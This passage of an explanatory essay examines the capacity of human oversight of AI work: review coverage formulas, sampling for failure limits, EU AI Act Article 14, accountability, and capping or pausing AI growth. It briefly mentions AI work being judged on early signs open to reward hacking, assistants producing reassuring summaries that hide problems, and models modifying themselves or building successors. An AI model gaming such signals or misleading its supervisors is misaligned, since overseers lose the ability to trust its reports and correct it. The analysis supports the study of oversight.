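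A better assistant might achieve that if it could take over the whole review. But suppose a fifth of the original half hour has to stay human, perhaps because a person must understand the decision well enough to answer for it. If f is that share and the assistant makes the rest s times faster, the total gain is

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is 0.2, the gain cannot exceed a factor of five, however fast the assistant is. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law when they apply it to programs that only partly benefit from faster hardware.

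| How much faster the rest becomes | Minutes per item | Coverage of 20,000 items | Coverage of 200,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 30% | 3% |
| 2 times | 18 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 times | 8.4 | 100% | about 11% |
| 100 times | 6.2 | 100% | about 14% |
| No time at all | 6 | 100% | 15% |

Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold speed-up of the assisted part, and going from tenfold to a hundredfold saves about two more minutes per item. Steady growth in the work can also cancel a large one-time gain. If the volume triples every 15 months, roughly the pace at He's company, it will grow fivefold in about 22 months, and coverage will return to its starting level.

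The fifth is an assumption, and it depends partly on what people choose to review. An organisation could have someone approve a software release instead of each of the 500 changes in it. This would take much less human time per change, but the person would also be much less likely to notice a problem in any particular change. An organisation can lower the human share this way only if it has another reliable check on the individual changes.

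### Averages and total failures

Some kinds of checking don't have to grow with the amount of work. Estimating an average failure rate from a random sample takes about the same number of reviews for 20,000 items as for 200,000. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 reviews that find no failures can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at either volume.

But a constant rate allows more failures as the volume grows. At 1 in 1,000, there could be 20 failures among 20,000 items and 200 among 200,000. An organisation that wants to keep the total below 20 must show that the rate at the larger volume is below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean reviews. In general, for a limit of F failures among N items, the number of reviews is about

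3 × N ÷ F

so it grows in proportion to the volume. With F at 20, people have to review about 15% of the items at either volume. The formula is an approximation and stops working for very small limits. If even one failure is too many, people have to review 95% of the items to have a 95% chance of finding it.

At six minutes each, the 30,000 reviews would take all of the team's 3,000 hours. By the factor-of-two theorem, a model judge that is no more accurate than the system it grades can at most halve the number of labels needed to estimate an average.

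A team can collect reviews over several weeks if the system and its tasks stay the same. At 3,000 reviews a week, it would have 30,000 after ten weeks. But a new model can fail in new ways, so the team would have to start again after each major update. Frequent updates can therefore create a shortage of evidence even if the amount of work does not grow.

Whether the error rate or the total number of failures matters more depends on the harm. A company that corrects wrong invoices can budget for a steady error rate. If each failure exposes patients' records, ten times as many failures harm ten times as many people, and a larger volume of correct work doesn't reduce that harm.

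### Shortages that computing power can and cannot end

A shortage of reviewer hours is the kind most likely to be temporary, because companies can buy AI assistants, hire people and drop reviews that find nothing. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to spend more on checking where failures cost them money, as in health care and finance, and little where the harm is spread among outsiders. Some of the present shortage may therefore exist because companies are unwilling to pay for reviews. If the law required them to compensate people for failures, they could end up doing more reviews even if checking became no cheaper.

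More ground truth is harder to get when the answer takes years to appear. For the city that wants to replace its diesel buses, an assistant can check today's electricity price in minutes. It can also compare the new batteries with older ones and find mistakes in the forecast, but nobody can confirm that these batteries last eight years until eight years have passed. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could produce before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

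Waiting for outcomes takes few reviewer hours, and an organisation can wait for a thousand at once. But AI systems change in the meantime. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a result that takes eight years will concern a model that went out of use long ago. The result can still improve later forecasts to the extent that newer models make similar mistakes. Until it arrives, overseers have to rely on earlier signs, which are open to reward hacking.

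Some questions have no correct answer. For example, a city may have to decide whether cleaner air is worth higher bus fares. An assistant can estimate both effects and explain who would gain or lose, but people who accept all its figures may still disagree. Asking 10,000 residents instead of 100 would measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it. Catalini and colleagues expect humans to keep settling such conflicts. In practice, someone, such as an elected council, needs the authority to decide, and other people need a way to challenge the decision.

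### Human authority in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

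Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that the EU AI Act calls for human oversight without treating it as an ability that people have to develop. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, and another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But these requirements do not ensure that enough such people exist. If too few do, organisations may comply by giving the title of overseer to someone without the time or skill to do the job.

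Article 14 generally sets no minimum number of hours or reviews. But when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. An assistant may make each confirmation faster, but it can't replace either person. The law therefore reserves part of the work for humans, like the fifth in the coverage example, until legislators change it.

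The wider argument is that a company remains responsible for work it delegates to AI. A 2026 article in the National Law Review takes financial regulation as its model. Firms that trade securities must name the people who supervise their automated systems, and the firms remain liable when a trading algorithm malfunctions. The article proposes that companies using highly autonomous AI likewise name a senior person who is accountable for it. That person would need the power to pause or restrict the system, and enough understanding to know when to do so.

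The need for accountability is a strong reason to keep a person in charge, since an AI system cannot lose a licence, pay damages or explain itself to voters, but it is a weaker reason to expect a lasting shortage. Accountability does not require a fixed amount of checking. A trading supervisor can answer for millions of trades without reading each one, provided the supervisor could have known about a serious problem and stopped it. The practical limit is how much activity one person can understand well enough to accept responsibility for. Good assistants could raise that limit, but they could also hide it by producing reassuring summaries that the supervisor cannot question.

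Insurance can spread the cost of failures. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell AI work with a guarantee and pay if it goes wrong, which would give them a reason to check the work carefully. Insurance and guarantees help with losses that money can repair, but they do little for harm too large for any insurer to cover, or for a decision that people reject because they never gave anyone the right to make it.

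### More people, more AI or slower growth

Adding more AI assistants is the quickest way to increase review capacity, because a company can start using them within weeks. However, people still have to do part of each review, wait for facts that take time to emerge, and settle who makes the decisions.

Training more people directly addresses the shortage of expertise but takes longer. Without faster review, covering 200,000 items would take more than 3,300 reviewers instead of 100. Xie and Cullen propose teaching people to oversee AI at every stage of education, and expect this to cost less than constantly revising rules to keep up with technology. They offer no cost figures and have not tested the idea. Broad education might help the public notice harm from the AI systems they use every day, but it would not quickly produce people who can judge a new training method.

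Specialists need practice on realistic cases. Companies could use planted faults for training as well as measurement by showing junior reviewers the answers afterwards. Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice to replace lost junior work, but they warn that if a simulation reproduces a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it too. Simulated practice can teach people what is already known, but judging unfamiliar systems still takes experience with real ones.

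Handing oversight to AI removes the limit on how much can be reviewed, because no item needs human time. This may be sensible for work that is easy to test and undo. For other work, an organisation would depend on AI overseers that can share blind spots, and its staff would gradually lose the experience they need to notice when those overseers fail. Catalini and colleagues also consider the view that giving up control is acceptable because people regard AI systems as successors whose wellbeing counts. They represent this view in their measure of welfare as a number between 0 and 1, which evidence about review accuracy cannot settle.

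The remaining option is to let AI work grow only as fast as people can oversee it. Catalini and colleagues express a version of this as a cap:

amount of AI work ≤ tolerated harm ÷ (share that would cause harm × share unchecked)

Suppose an organisation tolerates 20 harmful results a week, and 1% of unchecked work is harmful. If it checks half of the work, it can let AI handle 4,000 items a week. If it checks 90%, it can let AI handle 20,000. This assumes that the checks catch every harmful result, but a cap on harmful results is useful because an organisation that wants to use more AI has to improve its oversight first.

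This cap slows the use of AI. Slowing development would delay the next model, which would give people time to collect more reviews of the current one, learn from outcomes that take a long time to appear, and train specialists. Computing power can't fully replace any of these. If review capacity grows by 50% a year while the work doubles, coverage falls by a quarter each year, from 30% to about 17% after two years. If the work stopped growing, coverage would rise from 30% to 100% in about three years. A short pause would achieve much less, unless people used it to fix a particular problem.

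Catalini and colleagues doubt that a country would pause alone. They describe its security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ (psi) is how much the rival's progress threatens it. A lone pause lowers the first term and leaves the rival free to advance. However, if both countries slow down by the same amount and ψ is 1, neither loses any security by this measure. The formula also gives no credit for greater safety. It is therefore an argument against pausing alone rather than against slowing together, which would require each side to verify that the other had really slowed. That takes access to data centres and records, the kind of authority that outside evaluators already struggle to obtain.

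According to Murray, Catalini would rather change companies' incentives than slow development. He thinks competition would defeat any attempt to restrict AI to assisting people. The National Law Review article also does not advocate halting progress, but it suggests requiring documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Such a rule would slow development where a mistake could carry over into later models, provided that the approver had enough evidence and could refuse.

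A pause also helps only if people use it to find out what went wrong. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations for two days shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not find out what had gone wrong during that time.
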